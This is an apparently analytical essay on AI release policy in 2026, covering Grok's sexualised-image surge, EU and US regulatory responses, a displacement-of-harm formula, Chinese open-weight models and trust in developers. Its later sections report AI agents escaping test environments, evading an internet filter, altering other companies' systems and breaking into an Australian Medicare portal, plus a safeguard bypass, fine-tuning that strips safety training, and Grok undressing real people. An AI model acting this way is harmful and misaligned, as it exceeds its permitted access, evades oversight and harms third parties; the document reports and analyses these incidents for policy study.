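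These totals do not show how many images lacked consent, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate did not examine the prompts or original photographs, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. Some people, like Musk, asked for pictures of themselves. But a researcher at Trinity College Dublin found that nearly three-quarters of about 500 posts requested non-consensual images of real women or minors, according to The Guardian. That sample is too small for a reliable total, but it suggests the problem went well beyond a few abusive users.

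### Blocks, investigations and xAI's restrictions

Governments reacted within days. On 2 January, India's information technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done about the images and warned that the company could lose its protection from liability for users' posts. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. Both restored access within a few weeks, after X told them about new safeguards.

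At first X put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying customers. On 14 January it said that nobody could use the account to show real people in revealing clothing.

The restrictions left gaps. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that people could still make sexual images privately on Grok's app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the sample were still available on X on 15 January. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* recounts that Reuters also found Grok would sexualise pictures even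 when users said the subjects had not consented.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. It could not investigate how people made illegal images with the separate Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. By 14 October Ofcom had issued no provisional findings on whether X had broken the law.

Ofcom secured changes without a ruling. After it contacted xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, the company restricted pictures of real people in revealing clothing on the separate service. It later stopped people with British internet addresses from viewing, making or sharing pornography with Grok's image generator. The second restriction protects children in Britain from seeing pornography, but it does not stop someone abroad from using the generator on a British woman's photograph.

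The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. The Commission had not reached a decision when she wrote on 3 December.

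### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026, companies that break the EU's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Providers must build in safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

The ban may not cover everything that caused the outcry. It applies to realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activities (Mantzarlis, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). Many of Grok's images showed people in bikinis, which researchers counted as sexualised but might not meet this definition. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid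 gender violence pushback*, 2026).

On the ban's first day, Mantzarlis found that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still available in Germany and Italy. The one that seemed to have closed was under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The sites might treat a real person's photograph differently, but their main safeguard appeared to be asking users to confirm they had consent.

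At least two of the sites said they used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba cannot recall copies that operators already have.

These results show that the ban had achieved little by its first day, but they don't show how well it will work. Authorities can now act against the sites, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools off their services. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the ban to make the images harder to produce and to push large companies towards better safeguards.

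### Did the practice become ordinary?

If Grok had made undressing people in images seem ordinary, demand should have stayed high after xAI restricted the feature. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts from November 2025 to the start of April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most came between late December and 11 January, but there were still more than 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, even though Grok seemed to have stopped complying.

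The decline suggests that most of the surge depended on a free tool that worked and on the attention around it. Some users kept asking, perhaps out of habit or to test the restrictions. The March figure would be evidence of a lasting change only if it was higher than the figure for an ordinary month before the surge.

Traffic to similar tools is harder to interpret. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* gives a count from just before the surge, and Mantzarlis gives one from a year later. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue gives a count for the winter and cites an older one by Graphika, a company that analyses online networks.

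| Period | Sites counted | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| One month in 2023 | Graphika's 34 providers | Over 24 million unique visitors |
| October 2025 | Ten leading sites followed by Indicator | Over 10 million visits |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | The ten busiest sites found by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 161 million visits, or about 54 million a month |
| October 2026 | The leading sites studied by Mantzarlis | Over 38 million visits, including 6.3 million from the EU |

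The two October figures may cover different sites, since new ones often replace old ones, so the nearly fourfold difference between them may not reflect how much traffic grew over the year. The winter count also includes face-swapping and general image-editing tools. A reliable comparison would follow the same sites, and their replacements, before and after December 2025. Even then, the growth might have begun before that month. Clothoff, one of the best-known sites, had already more than doubled its average traffic by October 2025.

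The counts of Grok images cover pictures and requests, and people can use a tool they disapprove of, so attitudes have to be measured separately. In 2024, Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues published a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Respondents generally considered deepfake pornography harmful, but 1.8% admitted to acts such as making it, sharing it or threatening to share it. Repeating the survey could show whether disapproval has weakened.

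Changes to other developers' policies would also be informative if they came after January 2026 and the developers had no other reason to make them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, but this does not meet the test because it came before the surge on X. Fictional erotica also does not require a picture of a real person, so a developer could permit it and still refuse to undress people in photographs.

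Evidence about the companies that distribute these tools is mixed. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found undressing apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer found them in June. In December, however, Mantzarlis found that undressing sites still relied on services from mainstream companies, including Google, and that Meta was running advertisements for the platform behind one of the sites. The companies may have tightened their policies but not enforced them consistently.

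### Did the backlash tighten the rules?

The EU ban is the best evidence for a backlash. According to AFP, member states and the European Parliament used the revision of the AI Act to prohibit the practice explicitly after the Grok scandal. Caroli also attributes the ban to Grok. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament who helped design the ban, gave the broader reason that, in his view, the Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem through its rules for platforms.

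Grok also seems to have affected the timing of the ban. The AI Act was already under revision, so legislators had a convenient opportunity to add it. Without millions of images on a major platform, they might have left the subject for later, especially since the revision was meant to simplify regulation. It is less likely that they would have ignored the undressing sites indefinitely, since those sites were already large.

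Some of the new restrictions were under way before the Grok surge. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that American and British rules now require platforms to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours. The American rule comes from the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, seven months before the surge. In the UK, the surge made existing plans more urgent. In September Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate deepfakes.

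Stricter rules do not necessarily make a practice rarer. Shultz and colleagues found that about one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in deepfake pornography or were associated with it, for instance by a page that placed their portrait next to an undressing tool. They say most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* reports that undressing services adapted to regulation and public scrutiny between August 2025 and March 2026.

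The two readings are compatible, since users may have come to think that undressing people in images was more common while officials made their disapproval clearer. The evidence of a backlash among governments is strong, but there is much weaker evidence that people came to accept the practice, partly because researchers measured the images far more closely than opinions.

A stricter American rule could have prevented much of the surge on X. xAI introduced its main restriction about two weeks after the launch, so it could have met a requirement to have the restriction in place before release. Some users would have gone to other sites, but their pictures would not have appeared automatically under the victims' posts. With a smaller surge, the EU might have adopted its ban later or in a weaker form. A full estimate of the spillover would have to subtract any harm that the earlier ban prevents,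 which nobody could measure in the ban's first week.

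## Whether restriction moves the harm elsewhere

If one country restricts its AI models, some people will use another country's instead. Supporters of permissive release argue that when a careful country does this, users turn to developers who take fewer precautions, so people abroad would be safer if it had allowed the release. Whether that is true depends on how many harmful users switch and how much damage they do afterwards.

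### The break-even share

Suppose people would put a model to *U* harmful uses if its home country permitted the release, and each use would do *h* units of harm. Under a restriction, a share *s* of these uses moves to a substitute and does *h′* units of harm each. The others do not happen. Total harm is *Uh* with permission and *Ush′* with restriction, so the spillover of permission is

*S* = *U*(*h* − *sh′*).

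With the earlier figures of 100 uses and 80% displacement, permission adds 20 units of harm if each use does 1 unit with either model (*h* = *h′* = 1). If each displaced use instead does 1.5 units, the spillover is −20, so the restriction increases harm. These numbers are illustrative.

The spillover is zero when *s* = *h*/*h′*, the break-even share. If *h′* is 1.5 times *h*, the restriction increases harm when more than two-thirds of the harmful uses move. If *h′* is no greater than *h*, the break-even share is at least 1, so the restriction cannot increase harm even if every user finds a substitute. Supporters of permissive release therefore have to show that the substitute is more harmful per use, as well as easy to find.

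When a government restricts a hosted model, the harm could plausibly move elsewhere, because users may switch to a downloaded model, where no provider can filter answers or close accounts. This is less plausible when the restricted model is open-weight, because users could already have removed its safeguards. Some of them might even move to a hosted service, where a provider can monitor them. The displacement argument is therefore a better defence of hosted access than of publishing weights.

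The formula leaves out people who use the model for defence. Suppose 50 defenders would each prevent 1 unit of harm with the restricted model but only 0.3 with whatever else they can get. Under the restriction, they would prevent 35 fewer units of harm. In the case where permission adds 20 units of harm through misuse, it would still leave other countries 15 units better off overall.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests assessing open-weight models by their "marginal risk", the risk they add to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is the same comparison. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much marginal risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones. Researchers have measured refusals and hacking skill, which bear on *h* and *h′*, but these measurements don't show how much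 harm results. Adoption figures bear on *s*, but they mostly describe lawful users, who may behave differently from criminals.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it.

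Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees too.

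Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the United States had never applied export controls to an AI model, only to the chips used to train one. The order was an unpublished letter, and nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that an American power to switch off AI overnight would damage the economies that rely on it and the American companies that sell it.

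Anthropic complied but objected that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. It supported letting the government block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

The government reversed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. In a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that work on the risks had "yielded significant progress". Four days later the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests.

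*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI accepted a limited preview but argued that such a process should not become permanent because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad.

The withdrawal may have prevented little misuse. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. For those tasks, *h′* was close to *h*, and an attacker lost little when Fable 5 was withdrawn. However, Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, and the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated. A broader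 bypass might have exposed abilities that no substitute had.

Anthropic's older models also stayed on sale throughout, so the easiest substitute for many Fable 5 customers was another American hosted model whose use the same company monitored. Such switching gives no reason to expect *h′* to exceed *h*.

### Was GLM-5.2 a response?

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the directive. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence and call the launch the market's reply. They see the same motive in an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen, which Rio de Janeiro's city government published a day later, and in Fugu Ultra, which the Japanese company Sakana advertised as free of export-control risk.

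The directive is very unlikely to have caused Z.ai to build the model, because there was too little time between the two events. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 am Beijing time on 13 June. Z.ai offered GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers that same day and published the weights on 16 June (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The model has 753 billion parameters, and nobody could train one that size in a day. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* says the model looked at first like an incremental update to GLM-5.1.

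Z.ai could still have brought the launch forward by a few days. It could also have used the interval before 16 June to decide to publish the weights, but this is less likely because the company was already known for open-weight models. A release schedule or a message to subscribers from before 12 June would help settle the question. The marketing is easier to explain as a response, because Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai promoted the model by promising borderless access.

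GLM-5.2 would therefore have been available with or without the directive, so the directive could change only how many people chose it. In principle, the withdrawal offered a good way to measure *s*. Fable 5 became unavailable everywhere at once, on a day customers could not have predicted, so a company that sells access to many models could compare what the same customers used before and after. But GLM-5.2 launched the next day, which complicates the comparison because some customers would have tried the new model anyway.

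### How many people use Chinese models

The most quoted figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. National Law Review instead gives 61% as the share of all tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* reports a lower figure for businesses. The other figures in the table come from National Law Review.

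| Figure | What it counts | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| About 61% on OpenRouter in 2026 | Text processed through one service | Use of ChatGPT and other services that people reach directly |
| At least 30% of enterprise use on OpenRouter every week since February 2026 | Business use of the same service | Companies that buy directly from a developer |
| Over 1 billion downloads of Qwen | Downloads of a family of models | How many people ran them, or for what |
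| Qwen as the base of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face | Modified versions that developers upload | How much anyone uses each version |
| Nearly 1,000% growth in DeepSeek downloads since January 2025 | Growth in downloads | The number at the start |

Token counts also give extra weight to customers who run long automated tasks, and those customers have the most reason to choose a cheap model.

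Most of this growth cannot be a reaction to the June directive, because it began more than a year earlier. Price and the freedom to run a model on one's own servers each explain part of it. A company that chose Qwen because it was cheap would have done so under any American release policy, so that choice does not count towards *s*. The figures do show that substitutes are easy to find and many developers already know how to use them.

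### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. National Law Review reports that K3 was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, although British and American testers found it well behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to make K3. He also said the company had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips and used them in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklist. The Chinese embassy called the comments "entirely unfounded", according to Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen in *US accuses Chinas Moonshot of stealing from Anthropics Fable*.

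Moonshot had limited time to train K3 on Fable 5's answers. The public could use Fable 5 for under three weeks before K3 appeared, from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so Moonshot must have done most of the work on it before Fable 5 became available. But a developer can add distilled answers late in training, and Moonshot could also have used answers from older Claude models. In February, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

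K3 strengthened officials who wanted to keep Chinese models out of the American market. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, their options included sanctions on the developers, official security warnings, and an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on US companies hosting the models. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would create just enough legal risk to deter regulated businesses. If officials also scared off the large cloud companies, he wrote, startups would turn to "sketchier providers".

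Ball was describing displacement from one host to another. The model would be the same, but a reputable cloud company might be more likely than a careless one to notice a customer planning an attack. Such a ban would change little for people outside the United States, since a criminal in a third country could still download the weights.

### The industry letters

On 22 July the Little Tech Association, which represents more than 200 startups, wrote to Washington opposing a ban and warning that restricting foreign models could leave the largest AI companies with a monopoly. Two days later, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM sent a second letter there supporting open-weight models, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. OpenAI signed later, as TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity'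 and 'accelerate innovation'* reports.

The second letter makes the displacement argument, warning against "premature restrictions" that would "drive innovation overseas", according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, describes the concern as restrictions driving more users to Chinese systems. The startups worried instead that a US ban on Chinese models would force them to buy more from American hosted providers. That would cost them money, but it would probably not increase misuse, because those providers' safeguards are generally harder to remove.

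Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, Microsoft sells them computing power, and startups want cheap software. The Decoder points out that restrictions would protect Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper rivals.

The letters contained little evidence on how many users would move. In one documented case of displacement, Hugging Face switched to a Chinese open-weight model during its July investigation. But Hugging Face was a defender, and it switched because of the providers' own safeguards, not a government rule. The case is therefore better evidence that restrictions can hinder defence than that they send criminals to worse tools.

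### The case for American open-weight models

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that banning open-weight models in the United States would leave the world market to China. Most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese, and closed American models cannot replace them for customers who want low prices and control over their own data. Hedlin thinks the United States is better placed to make open models safer because it leads in safety research and has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. American developers could remove dangerous abilities before release and build safeguards that are hard to strip out, and other countries could then adopt these methods.

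He also argues that if Washington proposed safety rules for open-weight models while having no capable ones of its own, Beijing could dismiss them as an attempt to hold back China's industry. If both countries had such models, both governments would be giving something up by accepting the rules.

Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. He would also have federal agencies favour secure American open models where they suit the work, and he would let closed-model companies sell the right to distil their systems.

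A safer model reduces harm only if potential wrongdoers use it instead of a more dangerous one. Someone looking for help with an attack can ignore the safer American model and download the least safe Chinese one. Hedlin's plan could still help by preventing casual misuse, or by drawing customers and investment away from less careful developers. The safeguards are the weakest part of the plan, because existing ones can fail after a few dozen training examples and a few minutes' work, according to AISI research cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Hedlin's proposal is much narrower than permissive release, since developers would have to meet safety criteria to be paid.

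Gomes makes a more general case that restriction can displace risk instead of reducing it. He distinguishes three policies:

- **Restriction without a supervised alternative.** Users move to unofficial channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, where authorities see less.
- **Restriction with a supervised alternative.** Governments subsidise access to monitored cloud services, which keeps more users where someone can audit them. People determined to avoid oversight still leave.
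- **Openness with controls in the hardware.** Developers publish weights, and mechanisms in the chips check how people run them.

He is mainly concerned about countries that cannot train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs. For many others, a downloaded model is the main way to use AI without sending their data to a foreign company.

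His evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not how many. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Estimating *s* would require knowing how many chips the buyers would have bought legally, and how many other buyers gave up. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research company Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools, but that figure counts an organisation with one such employee the same as one where everybody uses them.

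Gomes warns that restricting open weights would push activity out of places where someone can audit it. But people who run a downloaded model on their own computers are already outside such places, as he acknowledges when he discusses software for doing so. His point applies better to hosted models, or to users who rely on a large cloud company. The hardware controls he prefers would also have to deal with older chips that lack them.

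Gomes does point out that hosted models are not necessarily safe, because many providers let customers fine-tune them. In a 2024 experiment, Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. If a provider allows fine-tuning and does not check the resulting model, *h* for that model may be nearly as high as for a downloaded one.

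### Delay and rivals' progress

A person who is denied access to a model can switch immediately only if an equally good substitute already exists. Open-weight models trail the best hosted models by several months, so *s* and *h′* are lower at first and rise later.

Suppose the 100 harmful uses are spread evenly over a year and 80% of them move. For the first six months the substitute is poor, and each displaced use does 0.5 units of harm. A better substitute with weak safeguards then appears, and each displaced use does 1.5 units. Permission would have added 50(1 − 0.4) = 30 units of harm in the first half of the year and subtracted 10 in the second, for a net increase of 20. The restriction therefore increases harm in the second half but is still worthwhile over the full year. At that rate, the losses would cancel the gains two years after the restriction began, by which time other models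 would probably have overtaken the restricted one.

The June directive made the delay less useful to defenders, because it took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it to find weaknesses. Only American organisations got it back on 26 June. In the second half of July, National Law Review described it as still limited to approved US institutions. Foreign defenders therefore waited longest, although attackers abroad had never had access to the model.

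A release can also improve the substitute, which the formula treats as fixed. Published weights give other developers a starting point. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Singapore's national model and K2-Think, from the United Arab Emirates, both build on Qwen. If the accusations against Moonshot are right, hosted models can also help competitors through distillation. If withholding a model reduced the substitute's harm from 1.5 to 1.1 units per use, with 80% of uses moving to it, the spillover of permission would change from −20 to +12. Displacement would then no longer justify permission, even though most users would still find another model.

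Restriction may also make rivals work harder. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that American chip controls pushed China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry, whose models it then gave away. The performance gap did narrow under the controls, but it might have narrowed faster without them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes China as still short of computing power. It cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations.

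### Restricting the substitutes

Washington's main measures in the autumn targeted Chinese developers and their chips. On 19 October it sanctioned five Chinese entities over alleged theft of Google's AI trade secrets, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). In November the Commerce Department restricted the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that suppliers now need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that let Chinese companies use more than the equivalent of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. On 23 November the department moved to blacklist a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, which denied diverting chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

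None of these measures bans publishing or downloading weights. If they work, they will reduce harm by delaying or weakening the next substitutes. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) suggests that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may slip to 2027, though this forecast came within days of the rule taking effect. Z.ai may also depend less on rented American chips than others do, since Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that GLM-5.2 was purportedly trained entirely on Huawei chips.

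China may itself reduce the supply of open-weight models. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export licences for the weights and core technology of the largest models, and it took comments until 15 November. A model would be covered if its training took at least 10^26 operations, it had at least two trillion parameters, or it ranked among the world's top ten on public evaluations. Foreigners could still use hosted Chinese services, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

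Under the draft rule, a successor to Kimi K3 of the same size would need a licence before foreigners could download it, so people blocked by an American restriction would have fewer alternatives. The displacement argument assumes that other countries will keep releasing what one country restricts, and the draft shows that this can change. In the short run, though, the rule could increase the supply of open models, because it exempts weights that are already public. ChinaTalk expects this to give companies an incentive to rush out large models before the rule is final.

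## Whether trust in developers can justify permissive release

Some supporters of permissive release trust developers to test their models thoroughly, hold back the dangerous ones and watch for misuse. They argue that binding conditions may only slow such companies down. President Trump relied on this idea in September 2026, when he described a safety accord with six technology companies as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

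### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way. People rely on bridges and train timetables without trusting them in any moral sense. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust also depends on another person's good will. Her example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without betraying them. Trusting someone means leaving them free to decide how to look after something valuable, which makes betrayal possible.

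In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political theorist Russell Hardin held that A trusts B to do a particular thing when A believes B has its own reasons to take A's interests into account, usually because B wants the relationship to continue. He called this "encapsulated interest" and thought trust did not require good will. On this view, it makes little sense to trust a company in general. A customer might trust a developer to keep its service running but not to delay a profitable release.

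On Hardin's account, people abroad also have less reason to trust a developer than its customers do. A developer that wants a bank to renew its subscription has a reason to protect the bank's data. It has no such relationship with a patient whose hospital someone attacks using its model. It may still protect the patient because its staff care, or because it fears lawsuits and bad publicity, but these deter it only if someone can trace the attack to the model.

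The philosopher Onora O'Neill objected to the common call to rebuild public trust. People who trust an untrustworthy institution are worse off, so she argued that the aim should be well-placed trust. Placing trust well requires evidence of competence, honesty and reliability that people can assess.

A government setting release policy needs warranted reliance, which means good evidence that developers will behave as expected. They might do so from conscience or because an auditor would catch them if they didn't, so the government doesn't have to decide whether executives are good people.

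### The argument and its premises

The case for permissive release from trust has four premises:

1. The developer will act responsibly.
2. The developer's conduct determines how people use the model.
3. There is good evidence for both of these claims.
4. The people who bear the risk may be bound by this judgement.

If all four are true, a government may let the developer release its models without binding conditions.

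Supporters are right that a developer knows its model better than any official does and can react to a new danger within hours. They are also right that clumsy rules do damage. For example, the American order against Fable 5 led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 from the defenders who were using it.

Rules might even weaken people's sense of responsibility. In an experiment published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six of ten Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price. A developer might likewise do only what the law requires. But the fine was small, and a regulator that can take a model off the market does more than charge developers for carelessness.

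The first premise also supports permissive policy less than it seems to. A rule that requires what careful developers already do adds only paperwork and perhaps some delay for them, so their good conduct is a reason to expect a well-designed rule to burden them little.

A permissive policy also covers every developer in the country. A government that adopts one because it trusts Anthropic or OpenAI would give the same permission to a company founded next year by people it knows nothing about.

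The fourth premise would still be doubtful even if the other three were true, because a government that accepts a risk for its own citizens has no obvious authority to accept it for people in other countries.

### Shelved models and paused training

OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. Shelving a model costs revenue and may let a rival get ahead, so this is better evidence of the company's motivation than a published promise. OpenAI also found the problem in its own tests, which counts in favour of its competence.

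The motive for the decision is less clear, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier and a US senator had opened an investigation. On Hardin's account, it does not matter whether the decision came from conscience or fear. However, a developer that holds back out of fear will do so only while others are watching it.

Developers have also paused training. Axios reported that in August OpenAI suspended the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment. The suspension lasted two weeks. Anthropic said the same month that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause that applied to its most capable models whenever they used tools. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet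 access.

All these pauses followed incidents, so they are good evidence that the companies will stop once something has gone wrong, but much weaker evidence that they would stop beforehand. Each company also decided for itself how long to pause.

Anthropic's detection of biological misuse on its hosted models, mentioned earlier, indicates that the company looks for dangerous misuse and acts on it, but outsiders cannot tell how much it misses. If it had caught ten abusers, for example, another ten would have escaped at a detection rate of 50%, and another 90 at a rate of 10%.

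### Promises that developers changed or did not keep

Anthropic sets its own safety rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In earlier versions, it promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

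Anthropic made this change openly. One argument for it is that a careful company that pauses alone may let a careless one take the lead, just as the country in the earlier example does worse by staying strict while its rival is permissive. But people who had relied on the old promise had no say in the change and no remedy. The exception also applies when competition is close, which is when a company is most tempted to compromise on safety.

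In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from 2023 onwards, using only what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders had no evidence to rely on, but it does not prove that the company did nothing, since it may have had good reasons to keep quiet about its security.

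In 2024, the Centre for Future Generations found that some developers had robust safety protocols while others had no structured framework. Özcan and colleagues cite that assessment and add that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to disclosing anything, so Meta did not break a promise. Özcan and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot verify whether companies apply such frameworks or whether the frameworks work.

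The incidents of 2026 involved several of the most prominent companies. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, OpenAI's models escaped from test environments, and Anthropic reported multiple cases in which Claude models reached other parties' real systems during testing. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, nearly four weeks after it opened the model to the public, according to Tech Policy Press.

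These disclosures are hard to score because each one shows both a failure of competence and some honesty. A developer that never looked for such incidents, or kept them secret, would appear to have a better record. Governments that judge developers by the failures they admit may therefore discourage disclosure.

### The Medicare incident

At about 4 or 5 am on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases this account on almost 100 pages of emails and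 text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours later |
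| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |

OpenAI wrote that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything. The company offered to brief the agency and supply its evidence.

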